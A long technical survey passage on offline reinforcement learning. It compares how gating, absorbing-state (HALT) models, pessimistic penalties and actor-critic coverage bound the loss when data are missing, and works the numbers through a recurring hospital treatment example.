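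Their next test used CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced. They divided the continuous states into 10,000 bins and collected 10,000 transitions, an average of one per bin. The behaviour policy was close to optimal but took random actions 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset. Averaged over 10 random seeds, the joint filter was the only method to beat both imitation and unfiltered Q-learning at every rate. Its lead over SPIBB was smaller. The two tied at most rates and thresholds, and the joint filter moved ahead at its best threshold. The main comparison reports each method at the best threshold from a short list, an advantage an agent wouldn't have without access to the real environment.

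The continuous task again used the simulated hopping robot, with 100,000 transitions from a near-optimal policy that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its actions otherwise. The experiment added a filter on the state to BCQ, which already filters on the action. A second generative model scored how typical each state was, and the backup gave a value of zero to next states that scored below the dataset's 2nd percentile. Over five seeds, BCQ first learned a policy better than imitation and then lost the improvement as training continued. With the state filter, its performance didn't collapse. In the main comparison, the filtered version could adjust its actions twice as much as BCQ, but it also did better at each of three settings where both had the same limit. This is good evidence that the state matters as well as the action, though it comes from one robot and a few runs.

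### What the error bound contains

The main theorem of Liu and colleagues applies to a version of their algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. It assumes that the n records are independent draws from a fixed data distribution μ. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the learned policy's suboptimality relative to a comparator is at most the sum of the following terms:

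| Source of error | Size in the bound | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited data | of order C·V·√(ln(N/δ)/n) / (1−γ)³ | more records |
| Density estimate | 6C·V·ε_μ / (1−γ)³ | a better estimate of μ |
| Completeness of the value functions | 8C·√ε_F / (1−γ)³ | a richer set of functions |
| Completeness of the policies | 2C·ε_Π / (1−γ)² | a richer set of policies |
| Unfinished evaluation | 3γ^(K−1)·V / (1−γ)² | more backups, K |
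| Exits by the comparator | V·ε_ζ / (1−γ) | a lower b, or data that cover the comparator |

V is the largest possible return, and N is the number of candidate value functions times the number of candidate policies. The factor C equals U/b, where U is an upper bound on how often any policy can visit any single pair at any one step. (For discrete states and actions, U is at most 1. For continuous ones, U and b are densities.)

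The ratio U/b takes the place of the all-policy coverage assumption in older theorems. Training controls the average error over the dataset, but the learned policy may visit pairs in different proportions. If the gate allows a pair, its estimated share of the data is at least b, and no policy visits it with probability above U. Any policy's probability of visiting an allowed pair is therefore at most U/b times the pair's estimated density, so its average error over allowed pairs is at most U/b times the average under that density. A single treatment that doctors never gave could make a concentrability coefficient infinite. The gate removes such treatments, and C is known once someone chooses b.

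A looser gate thus gives a larger C. With b = 10/n, a sensible-looking choice used in the two small problems, C grows in proportion to n, and the first term grows like √n instead of shrinking. The good results in those problems therefore don't follow from the theorem.

The density term arises because the gate uses an estimate μ̂ in place of the true μ. Its size depends on ε_μ, the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Completeness requires the set of candidate functions to contain a close approximation to the filtered backup of each of its members, and ε_F measures the remaining mean squared error, which more data won't remove. The policy term similarly measures how well the candidate policies can imitate choosing the action with the highest filtered value.

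The last term remains even with unlimited data and perfect function classes. It depends on ε_ζ, the discounted share of steps at which the comparator takes a refused action. Take γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, so that V is 100. If the comparator takes one refused action at the first step in 10% of episodes and none afterwards, ε_ζ is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The term then adds 100 × 0.001/0.01 = 10 to the bound, a tenth of the largest possible return.

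There is also a version for Q-iteration, which takes the maximum in every backup, as in the formula above. Its bound has an extra term that measures how far the comparator is from optimal under the filtered backup. Liu and colleagues say this term is often negligible in practice, but there is no general guarantee that it is.

### The absorbing state behind the proof

The proof compares the real problem with an auxiliary one in which every state has one extra action. This action leads to an absorbing state, which can never be left and where the reward is zero at every step. Any policy can then be turned into a truncated copy that follows the original until it would take a refused action, and takes the extra action instead.

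The filtered backup sets the values of refused pairs to zero. Without estimation error, evaluating a policy with this backup gives the exact value of the policy's truncated copy in the auxiliary problem. Truncated copies visit only allowed pairs and the absorbing state, whose value is known, so the usual error analysis applies to them with U/b in place of the concentrability coefficient.

The proof returns to the real problem by comparing each policy with its truncated copy. The learned policy earns at least as much in the real problem as its copy, because rewards after a refused action can't be negative. Truncation may, however, reduce the comparator's value. The comparator and its copy earn the same until the first refused action, after which the copy earns nothing and the comparator earns at most V. The exit term accounts for this loss.

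In the auxiliary problem for the hospital example, choosing treatment C ends the episode and earns no reward. The policy "drug, then the well-documented treatment" includes no refused action, so truncation does not lower its value, and the agent can match it given enough data.

The absorbing state appears only in the proof, not in the algorithm. If a deployed agent reaches a state where every action fails the test, all the filtered values are zero, so the agent chooses arbitrarily unless someone has added a separate response for this case.

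### MOReL: planning with a HALT state

In the same year, *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) introduced a different design that made the absorbing state part of the algorithm. MOReL first learns a model of the environment from the dataset and then plans inside that model. An agent that plans this way faces a problem similar to the one with treatment C, because it can find places where the model's errors make outcomes look better than they are and build its plan around them.

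The idealised algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the data.
2. Label a state-action pair "known" if the estimated probabilities are guaranteed to be within a total variation distance α of the true ones. Label every other pair "unknown".
3. Alter the model so that every unknown pair leads to an absorbing state named HALT, which gives a reward of −κ at every step.
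4. Find a good policy for the altered model with any standard planning method.

A state-action pair counts as unknown whenever the model's prediction for it has no accuracy guarantee, even if the prediction happens to be right. Unlike a test based on counts or density, this test can treat a pair that never occurs in the data as known if the model generalises from similar pairs that determine its outcome. A linear model could use the elliptical norm to decide which pairs are known.

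Rewards in this analysis lie between −R and R, and κ equals R, so HALT is as bad as the worst possible future. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the altered model exceeds its true value by at most an amount that depends on the model's accuracy on known pairs and on the estimated distribution of starting states. The bound holds for every policy, including those that visit unknown pairs, so the planner can't gain much by exploiting gaps in the data.

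The suboptimality relative to the best policy is at most

ε_π + (4R/(1−γ))·D₀ + (4γR/(1−γ)²)·α + (2R/(1−γ))·E[γ^T]

Here ε_π is the planner's error and D₀ is the total variation distance between the true and estimated starting-state distributions. T is the number of steps before the best policy first reaches an unknown state-action pair in the real environment, or infinity if it never does. Under suitable conditions, D₀ and α shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but the term with T may remain.

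With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, returns range from −100 to 100. If the best policy always reaches an unknown pair after 100 steps, the last term is 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 73. If it takes 500 steps, the term is only about 1.3, because rewards that late are discounted to almost nothing. The model also has to be very accurate, since keeping the term with α below 20, a tenth of the range, requires an α of about 0.0005 or less.

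Kidambi and colleagues construct problems in which the best policy spends a small share ε of its discounted time on state-action pairs missing from the data, and any offline algorithm loses at least R·ε/(4(1−γ)²·log(1/(1−γ))). For small ε, this matches the corresponding upper bound for MOReL up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. The loss from missing data therefore depends partly on the dataset, and in the worst case a better test for uncovered actions can't eliminate it.

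The tested version replaces the guarantee with a practical proxy. It trains four neural networks on the same data from different random starting weights, and labels a state-action pair unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. All four predictions can agree and still be wrong, so the theorem doesn't directly cover this version.

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots, with five datasets of a million steps each per robot. For each robot, one dataset came from a partly trained policy, and the other four came from mixtures of that policy, a noisy version of it, and random actions. MOReL had the best average return on 12 of the 20 datasets, compared with 5 for the next best algorithm. It led on all five datasets for the four-legged Ant and all five for Hopper, but on none for HalfCheetah.

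The effect of the HALT state is clearer in the comparison with ordinary planning. Without any safeguard, the planner often did as well as BCQ, but on three of the four robots its performance could fall sharply after a few hundred rounds of improvement. With the HALT state, learning was stable, and the value in the altered model never substantially exceeded the true return. The HALT state didn't make up for poor data, however. With data from an untrained policy, the return for Ant was 1,001, compared with 3,663 with data from the partly trained one.

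These results are now of historical interest. On D4RL, a public benchmark where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert, MOReL averaged 64.4 over 12 datasets and scored highest on 5 of them. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 80.8 for its method. MOPO, a method that penalises model uncertainty, averages 36.6 in the older comparison and 70.3 in the newer one, so some of the difference may come from changes in the benchmark or the implementations.

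Fang and colleagues also cut a simulated episode short when its next step looks too unlike the data, and they add a penalty for uncertainty in the region that remains. One part of their bound covers errors inside that region, and the other is 2R/(1−γ) times the probability that the best policy ever leaves it. The bound assumes that their uncertainty estimate is valid inside the region. This is a weaker assumption than validity everywhere, but the data still can't confirm it.

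### Guarantees without a coverage assumption

The bounds of Liu and colleagues and of MOReL hold for any dataset, but they may be too loose to be useful when coverage is poor. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, object that the term for missing data can exceed the largest possible loss. In the example with γ = 0.99 and V = 100, suppose the comparator leaves the data at the first step in 10% of episodes and takes refused actions from then on. Then ε_ζ is 0.1, and the exit term is 100 × 0.1/0.01 = 1,000. The true loss from these exits is at most 10, because they occur in a tenth of episodes and the comparator could get a return of at most 100 in each.

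The excess occurs because the formula counts a full return as lost at every refused step, although an episode can be lost only once. Yin and Wang make the same criticism of MOReL, and it applies to a simpler form of MOReL's bound, which also counts time spent on unknown pairs. The form with T counts only the first exit, and its last term never exceeds 2R/(1−γ), the full range of returns.

Yin and Wang's own analysis covers finite tables and episodes of H steps. They send every state-action pair with no records to an absorbing state with zero reward, and they subtract a penalty from the values of the recorded pairs. The first term in their bound on suboptimality is the expected number of steps of reward that the best policy would lose by entering the absorbing state. Suppose the best policy has a 20% chance of taking its first unrecorded action on day 4 of 10, and otherwise stays within the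 data. It loses seven days of rewards in those cases, so the term is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. The term always lies between 0 and H, and more data from the same doctors can't reduce it if they never take those actions.

The rest of the bound does shrink. Up to constants, logarithms and a smaller term, it is a sum over steps and covered pairs of

d*(s,a) · √(Var(s,a) / (n·d^μ(s,a)))

Here d* is the chance that the best policy reaches the pair before leaving the data, d^μ is the chance that the behaviour policy visits it, and Var is the variance of the reward plus the value of the next state. Pairs that the best policy rarely visits, or whose outcomes hardly vary, contribute little.

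The result assumes nothing about which pairs the data cover, but it needs a large enough dataset. The required size is inversely proportional to the behaviour policy's smallest nonzero probability of visiting any pair. The proof uses a lemma to ensure that each covered pair has at least half its expected number of records. If doctors actually give treatment C to one patient in 1,000, the lemma requires about 33,000 records for the three treatments and δ = 0.05, and the hospital has 1,000. A treatment that doctors use very rarely can therefore increase the number of records needed for the guarantee more than one they never use.

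Another approach leaves no exit term because it changes the definition of success. In *Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning with Arbitrary Data Support* (2024), Miyaguchi considers all environments that would produce exactly the same data distribution as the real one. These environments agree on every state-action pair that the behaviour policy could produce and may differ everywhere else. A policy's worst-case value is its lowest value across these environments.

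Miyaguchi proves that this equals the policy's value in a truncated environment, where every state-action pair outside the data's support leads to an absorbing state with zero reward. If rewards are nonnegative, the policy's value can't be lower than this in any environment consistent with the data. The absorbing state was originally a device for proofs, but here the value computed with it is the highest that anyone can guarantee from the data alone.

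A policy's worst-case value is never higher than its ordinary value, and the two are equal if the policy stays within the support. So if some optimal policy stays within the support, any policy that is nearly optimal in worst-case value is also nearly optimal in ordinary value.

The truncation depends on the true support, which the agent doesn't know, while the gates of Liu and colleagues and of Yin and Wang use the dataset. Miyaguchi's algorithm solves a single optimisation problem over the recorded transitions, without testing individual pairs or setting a threshold. It needs a number of records proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the best worst-case value, provided the candidate functions include the right ones for one worst-case optimal policy.

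The number of records needed also grows with the square of a coefficient similar to concentrability. This coefficient compares how often policies visit states inside the support with how often those states occur in the data. It is always finite in a finite problem, but a state that makes up a millionth of the data still belongs to the support and can raise the coefficient to as much as a million.

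The worst-case value also leaves out any benefit from untried treatments. Suppose two hospitals have identical records and neither has ever given treatment E, which cures everyone in one hospital and no one in the other. The policy "always give E" has a worst-case value of zero in both. In the first hospital, an agent could meet Miyaguchi's guarantee perfectly by giving treatment A and still earn only half as much as it would have with E.

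## What does an elliptical gate guarantee, and does a penalty do as well?

Liu and colleagues gate actions by data density, and Kidambi and colleagues by the accuracy of a learned model. A gate based on the elliptical norm u(s,a) leads to a simpler bound in a linear MDP. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, an episode lasts H steps, and refused actions count as having a value of zero. Then, with high probability, the learned policy satisfies

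suboptimality ≤ 2Hβτ + H · (the comparator's exit probability)

for every comparator policy at once. Here β is the multiplier from the regression bound, so the prediction error on an allowed action is at most βτ. The exit probability is the chance that the comparator takes at least one refused action during an episode. This bound combines standard arguments and does not come from any one paper.

### Deriving the gate's bound

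The agent plans backwards from the last day. For day h, it fits a linear function of the features to the recorded rewards plus its estimate of the next day's value. It clips the fitted value of each allowed action to between 0 and H − h + 1, the maximum total reward from day h through day H, and gives every refused action a value of 0. The result is Q̂ₕ(s,a), and its maximum over the actions is V̂ₕ(s). Every episode starts in the same state s₁.

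The fit tries to recover the exact backup of the agent's own estimate:

Bₕ(s,a) = r(s,a) + the expected value, over s′, of V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)

In a linear MDP, Bₕ is linear in the features whatever V̂ₕ₊₁ looks like, even if the gate has filled it with zeros. The regression bound therefore applies, and for every allowed action

|Q̂ₕ(s,a) − Bₕ(s,a)| ≤ β·u(s,a) ≤ βτ

Clipping can't make this error larger, because Bₕ lies in the same range.

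Now compare V̂ with what the learned policy π̂ really earns. If the agent takes an allowed action on day h, its estimate can exceed the true return by βτ from that day's fit, plus any excess in the next day's estimate. If every action fails the test, V̂ₕ is 0, and the true return can't be lower than that. The excess therefore grows by at most βτ a day:

V̂₁(s₁) − J(π̂) ≤ Hβτ

The errors add rather than multiply. Jiang and Xie give the general identity for discounted problems: the error in a policy's estimated return equals the average error of a single backup over the states and actions the policy visits, divided by 1 − γ.

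The comparator π may take refused actions. Let T be the first day on which it does so. Before day T, V̂ₕ is at least as large as the estimate for the comparator's own action, which is at most βτ below the exact backup. From day T onwards, the comparator can earn at most H − T + 1, and V̂ is at least 0. So

J(π) − V̂₁(s₁) ≤ Hβτ + the expected value of (H − T + 1), counted as 0 if there is no exit

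The expected value is at most H times the exit probability, and adding the two inequalities gives the bound.

With H = 10, β = 2, τ = 0.05 and an exit probability of 0.03, the agent may have overestimated the learned policy's return by 10 × 2 × 0.05 = 1 and underestimated the comparator's return by another 1. Exits add 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. The total is 2.3, out of a maximum return of 10.

Replacing H − T + 1 with H can make the bound much looser. If all the exits happen on day 8, each loses at most three days of reward, and together they add 0.09 to the bound instead of 0.3. Either way, the proof counts an exit only once per episode, so Yin and Wang's objection to earlier bounds doesn't apply.

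Because the regression bound holds for all feature vectors at once, nobody has to choose the comparator in advance. Suppose the doctors' usual practice earns 7.5 and never fails the test, while a bolder policy earns 9 but exits in 20% of episodes. Comparison with the bolder policy guarantees the agent at least 9 − 2 − 2 = 5, while comparison with usual practice gives a better guarantee of 7.5 − 2 = 5.5.

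The theory requires a β much larger than 2 for a ten-day problem, because the targets now range up to 10, which raises the noise term, and the weight vector can be as long as H√d. With ten features, λ = 1, 95% confidence and separate data for each day, the formula of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues gives a β of about 92. Keeping 2Hβτ at 2 would then require a τ of about 0.001, which means more than 800,000 records in every feature direction on every day. The bound shows which quantities matter and how they trade off, but it is far too loose to forecast results in a real hospital.

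### Why each day needs its own data

The derivation's one weak point is that the regression bound treats V̂ₕ₊₁ as a fixed function. If every day's fit uses the same patients, V̂ₕ₊₁ also depends on the noise in today's records.

The usual fix is a covering argument, which Jin and colleagues use in their main theorem. They choose a finite list of functions such that every V̂ that training could produce is close to one of them in every state. They then bound the error for each function on the list, sum the failure probabilities, and add a small term for the distance from V̂ to the nearest function. A longer list requires a larger β.

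A hard gate makes this difficult because it makes the value function discontinuous in the data matrix. Suppose that in some state an action has an estimated value of 8 and a norm of exactly 0.05, and that no other action passes the test. If a tiny change in the data matrix raises the norm to 0.0501, the action fails the test and V̂ drops from 8 to 0 in that state. A list of value functions built from closely spaced matrices therefore need not contain one close to every V̂. A gate that lowers values gradually between τ and 2τ would avoid this problem, but the bound would be somewhat looser.

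Splitting the data avoids the problem. Jin and colleagues do this for kernel methods, where the list can get very long. They divide the recorded episodes into H equal groups and fit each day's values on a different group. The last day gets the earliest episodes, so the estimate of tomorrow's value always comes from patients who arrived before the ones in today's fit. V̂ₕ₊₁ is then a fixed function with respect to today's noise, however many jumps it has.

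For d linear features, the split also reduces their β from order dH to order √d·H, ignoring logarithms. But each fit then has only 1/H of the episodes, which raises the elliptical norms by a factor of about √H. Splitting helps with 100 features and 10 days, because β falls tenfold while the norms roughly triple. It hurts with 10 features and 50 days, because β falls by a factor of about 3 while the norms rise sevenfold. Rashidinejad and colleagues also split their data, but they regard splitting as a proof device that practitioners can skip.

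### Subtracting a penalty instead

The gate treats an action with a norm just below τ exactly like one with thousands of records. A pessimistic agent makes finer distinctions, because it lowers each estimate by a penalty b that is large enough to cover the likely error and then picks the highest result. With the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use for a single decision, at 95% confidence, the hospital's three treatments come out as follows:

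| Treatment | Records | Average reward | Penalty, 1.55/√records | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 920 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| B | 79 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| C | 1 | 1.00 | 1.55 | −0.55 |

The agent gives A. The reason this works in general fits on one line, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe as folklore. Write r for true mean rewards and r̂ for estimates, and suppose that every estimate is within b of the truth. Then

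r(best) − r(chosen) ≤ r(best) − [r̂(chosen) − b(chosen)] ≤ r(best) − [r̂(best) − b(best)] ≤ 2b(best)

The chosen action is worth at least its lower estimate. That estimate is the highest of all the lower estimates, so it is no smaller than the best action's, which is at most 2b(best) below the best action's true value. The loss from choosing this action instead of the best one is therefore at most 2b(best), whatever the chosen action's own penalty. In the hospital example, the loss relative to A is at most 0.10, however little the hospital knows about C.

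Jin and colleagues extend this to several days with an algorithm they call pessimistic value iteration. In a linear MDP it works as follows:

1. Start from the last day, with the value after it equal to zero.
2. Fit the day's rewards plus the next day's estimated value by ridge regression.
3. Subtract β·u(s,a) from the fitted value of each action.
4. Clip the result to between 0 and H − h + 1.
5. Choose the action with the highest result, take that result as the state's value, and move back one day.

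With high probability, the suboptimality is at most

2β · (the sum of u(s,a) that the comparator expects to collect over an episode)

They state this for the best policy, though the same proof works for any comparator. The proof relies on the fact that the exact backup minus the penalised estimate lies between 0 and 2β·u(s,a) for every state and action. Since this difference is never negative, the agent never overestimates its own return, and the loss they call spurious correlation disappears from the bound, leaving only the uncertainty about the comparator's own actions.

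Suppose every action in a plain table has one certain result. If the best ten-day course of treatment has 99 records for each day and λ is 1, each norm is 0.1, so the ten norms add up to 1 and the bound is 2β. The bound doesn't depend on records of other treatments, so a hospital could have a thousand badly documented ones and get the same guarantee, though it would need a slightly larger β to cover them all.

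Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In their construction, only the first day's treatment matters, because it sets the probability of recovery. Every later day earns 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Either of two treatments could be the best, and the records determine their recovery rates only up to sampling error. For any algorithm, some version of this problem has an expected ratio of the loss to the comparator's sum of norms that is at least a fixed constant. The upper bound on the loss is 2β times that sum, so the two bounds differ by roughly a factor of β, which is of order dH.

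### The penalty achieves the gate's bound for every threshold

At first, the penalty's bound looks weaker than the gate's when the comparator sometimes leaves the data. A single action with a norm of 1 adds 2β to the sum, and 2β can exceed the largest possible return when β is large. The gate's bound adds at most H for an exit.

Clipping at zero removes the difference. Choose any τ, and let T be the first day on which the comparator takes an action with u > τ. The penalised agent knows nothing of τ, which appears only in the proof. Before day T, the comparator's return can pull ahead of V̂ by at most 2β·u(s,a) ≤ 2βτ per day. On day T the proof stops adding up norms and uses the fact that V̂ is at least 0, while the comparator can earn at most H − T + 1 from then on. Therefore

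J(π) − V̂₁(s₁) ≤ 2Hβτ + H · (the probability that the comparator exits at τ)

A pessimistic agent never overestimates its own return, so J(π̂) is at least V̂₁(s₁) and the suboptimality has the same bound. This is exactly what the gate achieved. But the gate achieves it for the one threshold built into the algorithm, and the penalised agent achieves it for all of them. Suppose that, with H = 10 and β = 2, a comparator has these exit probabilities:

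| Threshold τ | Exit probability | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6% | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 4.0 + 0.1 = 4.1 |

A designer who sets the gate at 0.05 gets 2.3. A penalised agent gets 1.4, and nobody had to find the best row.

The penalty's bound can be smaller than the gate's even when there are no exits. A gated agent may choose any allowed action, including one with a norm just under τ and an estimate that is too high, so its bound has to include Hβτ for its own choices. If the comparator's norm is 0.01 on each of the ten days, the penalty's bound is 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. With a gate at τ = 0.05, the bound is 1.0 for the agent's own choices plus 0.2 for the comparator's, or 1.2 in total. With the same data and the same valid β, the penalty's bound is never larger than the gate's.

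This compares bounds, and the actual returns can have the opposite order. Suppose that treatment X has 2,000 records averaging 0.60 and treatment Y has 400 averaging 0.64. With β = 2, the penalties are about 0.045 and 0.10, so the pessimistic agent prefers X, at 0.555 against 0.54. A gate with a threshold of 0.05 allows both, so the gated agent picks Y. If the averages are accurate, the gated agent does better by 0.04.

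### What the gate adds

The gate needs only τ to run, and for a table τ can be stated as a minimum number of records. The proof uses β to establish how good the resulting policy is, but the algorithm does not use it. A penalised agent uses β in every backup. If β is too small, the penalty fails to protect the agent. With 0.5 instead of 1.55 in the hospital's penalty, for example, treatment C scores 0.50 against 0.48 for A. If β is too large, the penalty outweighs the estimates. With the theoretical β of about 92 and returns of at most 10, every action with fewer than about 80 records in its direction ends up with a value of zero. A penalised agent therefore needs a tuned β, and tuning it without access to the real environment is no easier than choosing τ.

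A gate also produces a refusal, which a person or another program can observe and act on. Suppose a patient has a rare complication for which the hospital has tried three treatments, with one, one and two records. The penalties are 1.55, 1.55 and 1.09. No average reward can exceed 1, so all three lower estimates are negative and clipping turns them into zeros. The pessimistic agent breaks the tie arbitrarily, and its output doesn't distinguish this choice from a well-supported one. A gate that requires 30 records refuses all three treatments, and the hospital can then call a doctor.

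A penalised agent may also take an uncovered action deliberately. Suppose that ten patients had received treatment C instead of one, and that all ten did well. The penalty is then 0.49 and the lower estimate 0.51, which beats A's 0.45. The agent gives C, although a gate that requires 30 records would refuse it. The evidence supports giving C, because if it really succeeded only a quarter of the time, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about one in a million. Refusing C is a mistake here, and the penalty works better than the gate. The hospital may still want the refusal, for instance because ten patients are too few to reveal a rare side effect that the reward doesn't measure.

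An agent can use both a gate and a penalty. If it subtracts the penalty from allowed actions and gives refused ones a value of zero, it still never overestimates its own return. Its bound is then 2β times the sum of the norms the comparator collects before its first exit, plus H times the exit probability. This bound holds only for the threshold the agent uses, so adding a gate makes refusals visible but gives up the penalty's guarantee for every τ at once. A penalised agent that raises an alarm whenever its chosen action has a large penalty also has a gate, but applies it only when acting.

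### Averaging over a policy's actions

Both bounds so far add up the norms of individual actions. Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021), in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure coverage for a whole policy, using the elliptical norm of the average feature vector that a comparator encounters on day h. This norm is never larger than the average of the individual norms, and it can be much smaller.

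In the two-dimensional example with data matrix diag(100, 4), suppose that half of the comparator's patients get an action with features (0.6, 0.8) and the other half get one with features (0.6, −0.8). Both have a norm of about 0.40, so a gate at τ = 0.3 refuses both, the exit probability is 1, and the gate's bound is no better than the maximum return. The average feature vector is (0.6, 0), with a norm of only 0.06. The data give only a rough estimate of the second feature's weight, but an error in that weight has little effect on the average return because it raises the prediction for one half of the patients and lowers it for the other half by the same amount.

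To exploit this, Zanette and colleagues use an actor-critic method, in which a critic estimates the value of the current policy and an actor adjusts the policy to raise that estimate. Their critic finds the lowest value at the starting state consistent with the data. It may shift the fitted weights for each day h away from the regression solution, far in directions with few records and only slightly in directions with many, up to a limit αₕ. Finding the lowest value is a convex problem that standard software can solve. The actor then multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the critic's estimate, and the two steps repeat for T rounds. The final policy picks one of the T policies at random.

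Their guarantee holds for all comparators at once, including ones the actor itself could never represent. With values scaled so that none exceeds 1, the suboptimality is at most

2 · Σₕ αₕ · u(the comparator's average features on day h) + Σₕ νₕ + 4H√(log A / T)

Here A is the number of actions and νₕ is the misspecification on day h. The last term comes from unfinished optimisation, so more computing can shrink it without more data. With ten days and four actions, however, shrinking it to a tenth of the maximum return takes about 220,000 rounds, each of which requires solving a convex problem.

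The method applies no penalty to individual actions and has no absorbing state, so the value function stays linear in the features. The covering argument therefore involves a much simpler set of functions than in pessimistic value iteration, and αₕ grows like √d without splitting the data. The linear MDP assumption can also be relaxed. The backup of a linear function only needs to be approximately linear under any policy the actor may produce. Every linear MDP has this property, and so do some other problems.

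Zanette and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same sum of norms, multiplied by √d, for datasets with at least 2d³H³ records (two million for ten features and ten days). The upper and lower bounds then agree up to constants and logarithms, which closes the gap of order dH that Jin and colleagues had left. A factor of √d comes from the better algorithm, and the rest comes from a harder example in the lower bound.

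An agent deciding whether to refuse an action for a particular patient can't rely on this cancellation. In the example, the prediction for any one patient may be badly wrong even though the average over both halves is well determined. Jiang and Xie similarly note that, in policy evaluation, covering a policy's average features is enough to estimate its overall return, but accurate values for individual states and actions require the data to cover every feature direction the policy uses. The actor-critic bound is therefore better for judging a whole policy before deployment, while the norm of the single action is better for deciding when to call a doctor.

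### How quickly the loss shrinks

Elliptical norms depend on the dataset, so the bounds above don't give the number of records an agent will need. Rashidinejad and colleagues give that number for finite tables in terms of C*, the concentrability coefficient of the best policy. They choose the action or policy with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a penalty.

For a single decision with N records, the pessimistic agent's expected loss is at most of order √(C*/N), ignoring logarithms. In the hospital, C* is about 1.09, so the loss shrinks towards zero as records accumulate. Picking the highest average doesn't ensure this. When C* is 2 or more, no method can improve on the √(C*/N) rate in the worst case.

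When the concentrability coefficient is below 2, the best treatment makes up more than half of the data distribution, so an agent can find it by picking whichever treatment the doctors used most. This simpler method does better than the pessimistic rule, and its chance of error falls exponentially with N. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty lets the pessimistic rule achieve the best rate both below and above 2. A penalty strong enough to make the rule imitate the doctors is too strong when the doctors usually chose badly.

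Imitation loses this advantage once patients differ. With two or more states, the doctors' favourite treatment may be right for most patients and wrong for some, and copying it can cost C* − 1 even with unlimited data. At C* = 1.2, that is a loss of 0.2. The pessimistic rule now has the best possible rate for every C*, up to logarithms:

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N

where S is the number of states. The S/N part comes from states in which the dataset happens to contain no record of the best action. It plays the same role as the comparator's exits from a gate, but it shrinks as the data grow, because a finite C* means that the doctors do sometimes choose that action. If they never do, C* is infinite. Rashidinejad and colleagues suggest handling that case by requiring coverage only on a subset of state-action pairs and adding a term for the time the best policy spends outside it, which is close to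 what a gate's bound does.

For problems with many steps and a discount factor γ, their bound is of order √(SC*/((1−γ)⁵N)). With γ = 0.99, the factor (1−γ)⁻⁵ is 10¹⁰. Even with a single state and perfect coverage, the bound requires about 100 million records to keep the loss to a tenth of the maximum return, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their lower bound has (1−γ)³ in place of (1−γ)⁵, so the true requirement may be up to 10,000 times smaller. They believe a sharper penalty, based on the variance of outcomes, would close this gap.

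### Is pessimism the best response to missing data?

The lower bounds of Jin and colleagues and of Zanette and colleagues suggest that pessimism is the best an offline agent can do. Xiao and colleagues show that this depends on how one scores the agent. They study a single decision among k treatments, with a fixed number of records nᵢ for each, and compare rules that pick the highest value of

average reward + α/√nᵢ

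A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives a rule that uses only the averages, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favours treatments with few records. For any moderate α, positive or negative, the worst-case loss is of order 1/√(the smallest nᵢ), and no rule can improve on that by more than a logarithmic factor. This bound covers the optimistic rule even though optimism seems absurd when there is no chance to learn from the result.

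In the hospital example, treatment C has one record, a success, and A is known to earn 0.5. If C really earns 0.25, the optimist picks C and loses 0.25. If C always works, the pessimist picks A and loses 0.5. One record isn't enough to tell these two cases apart, so every rule does badly in at least one of them. A score based on the worst case over all possible rewards is the same for every rule, because the least-tested treatment determines it.

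The rules do fail in different cases. A pessimistic agent does well if at least one good treatment has many records. An optimistic agent does well if there is a good treatment and every worse one has many records, since it can then rule those out. In simulations with 100 treatments, pessimism did best when the data concentrated on one good treatment, and optimism did best when the data had few records of the good treatments but covered the rest.

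The conditions for optimism are harder to meet. Suppose that m of the k treatments, picked at random, have plenty of records and the others have one each. Xiao and colleagues calculate that their bound for the pessimistic rule is smaller than their bound for the optimistic rule with probability at least 1 − m!(k−m)!/k!. This is one half for one well-documented treatment out of two, but 99.6% for five out of ten. Doctors mostly repeat what seems to work instead of picking treatments at random, which should favour pessimism further.

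Xiao and colleagues prove that, unlike online learning, offline learning has no rule that does nearly as well on every problem as the best reasonable rule for that problem, even with only two treatments. They compare two mirror-image problems, one where the first treatment is better and one where it is worse. A rule tilted slightly towards the first treatment makes fewer errors in the first problem, and a rule tilted the other way makes fewer in the second. Any single rule falls short of at least one of these, and the ratio of its loss to the better rule's loss grows without limit as data accumulate.

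The losses behind this result are tiny. In the construction, the two treatments have true averages of 1 and 0. With 100 records for each, the rule that picks the higher observed average chooses the wrong treatment less than once in a trillion datasets. For one choice of constants, a tilted rule errs at least 15 times less often, but the difference is too small to matter to a hospital. The result rules out one definition of the best rule and gives little reason to fear large losses.

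Xiao and colleagues then look for a standard that favors pessimism. They divide each rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best treatment's value when one already knows which treatment is best. By this measure the pessimistic rule is within a logarithmic factor of optimal, while the other two rules can be arbitrarily worse. The criterion restates the one-line proof as a requirement that the loss be small whenever the data describe the best option well. Jin and colleagues use a similar weighting in their lower bound, dividing the loss by the comparator's norms.

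They present this as a description of what pessimism is good at and don't claim that everyone should adopt the criterion. The criterion suits a hospital that believes its doctors have already tried something good. If the records contain only treatments that fail, a gate or a penalty will confine the agent to those treatments, and only an agent that chooses a poorly documented one could do better.

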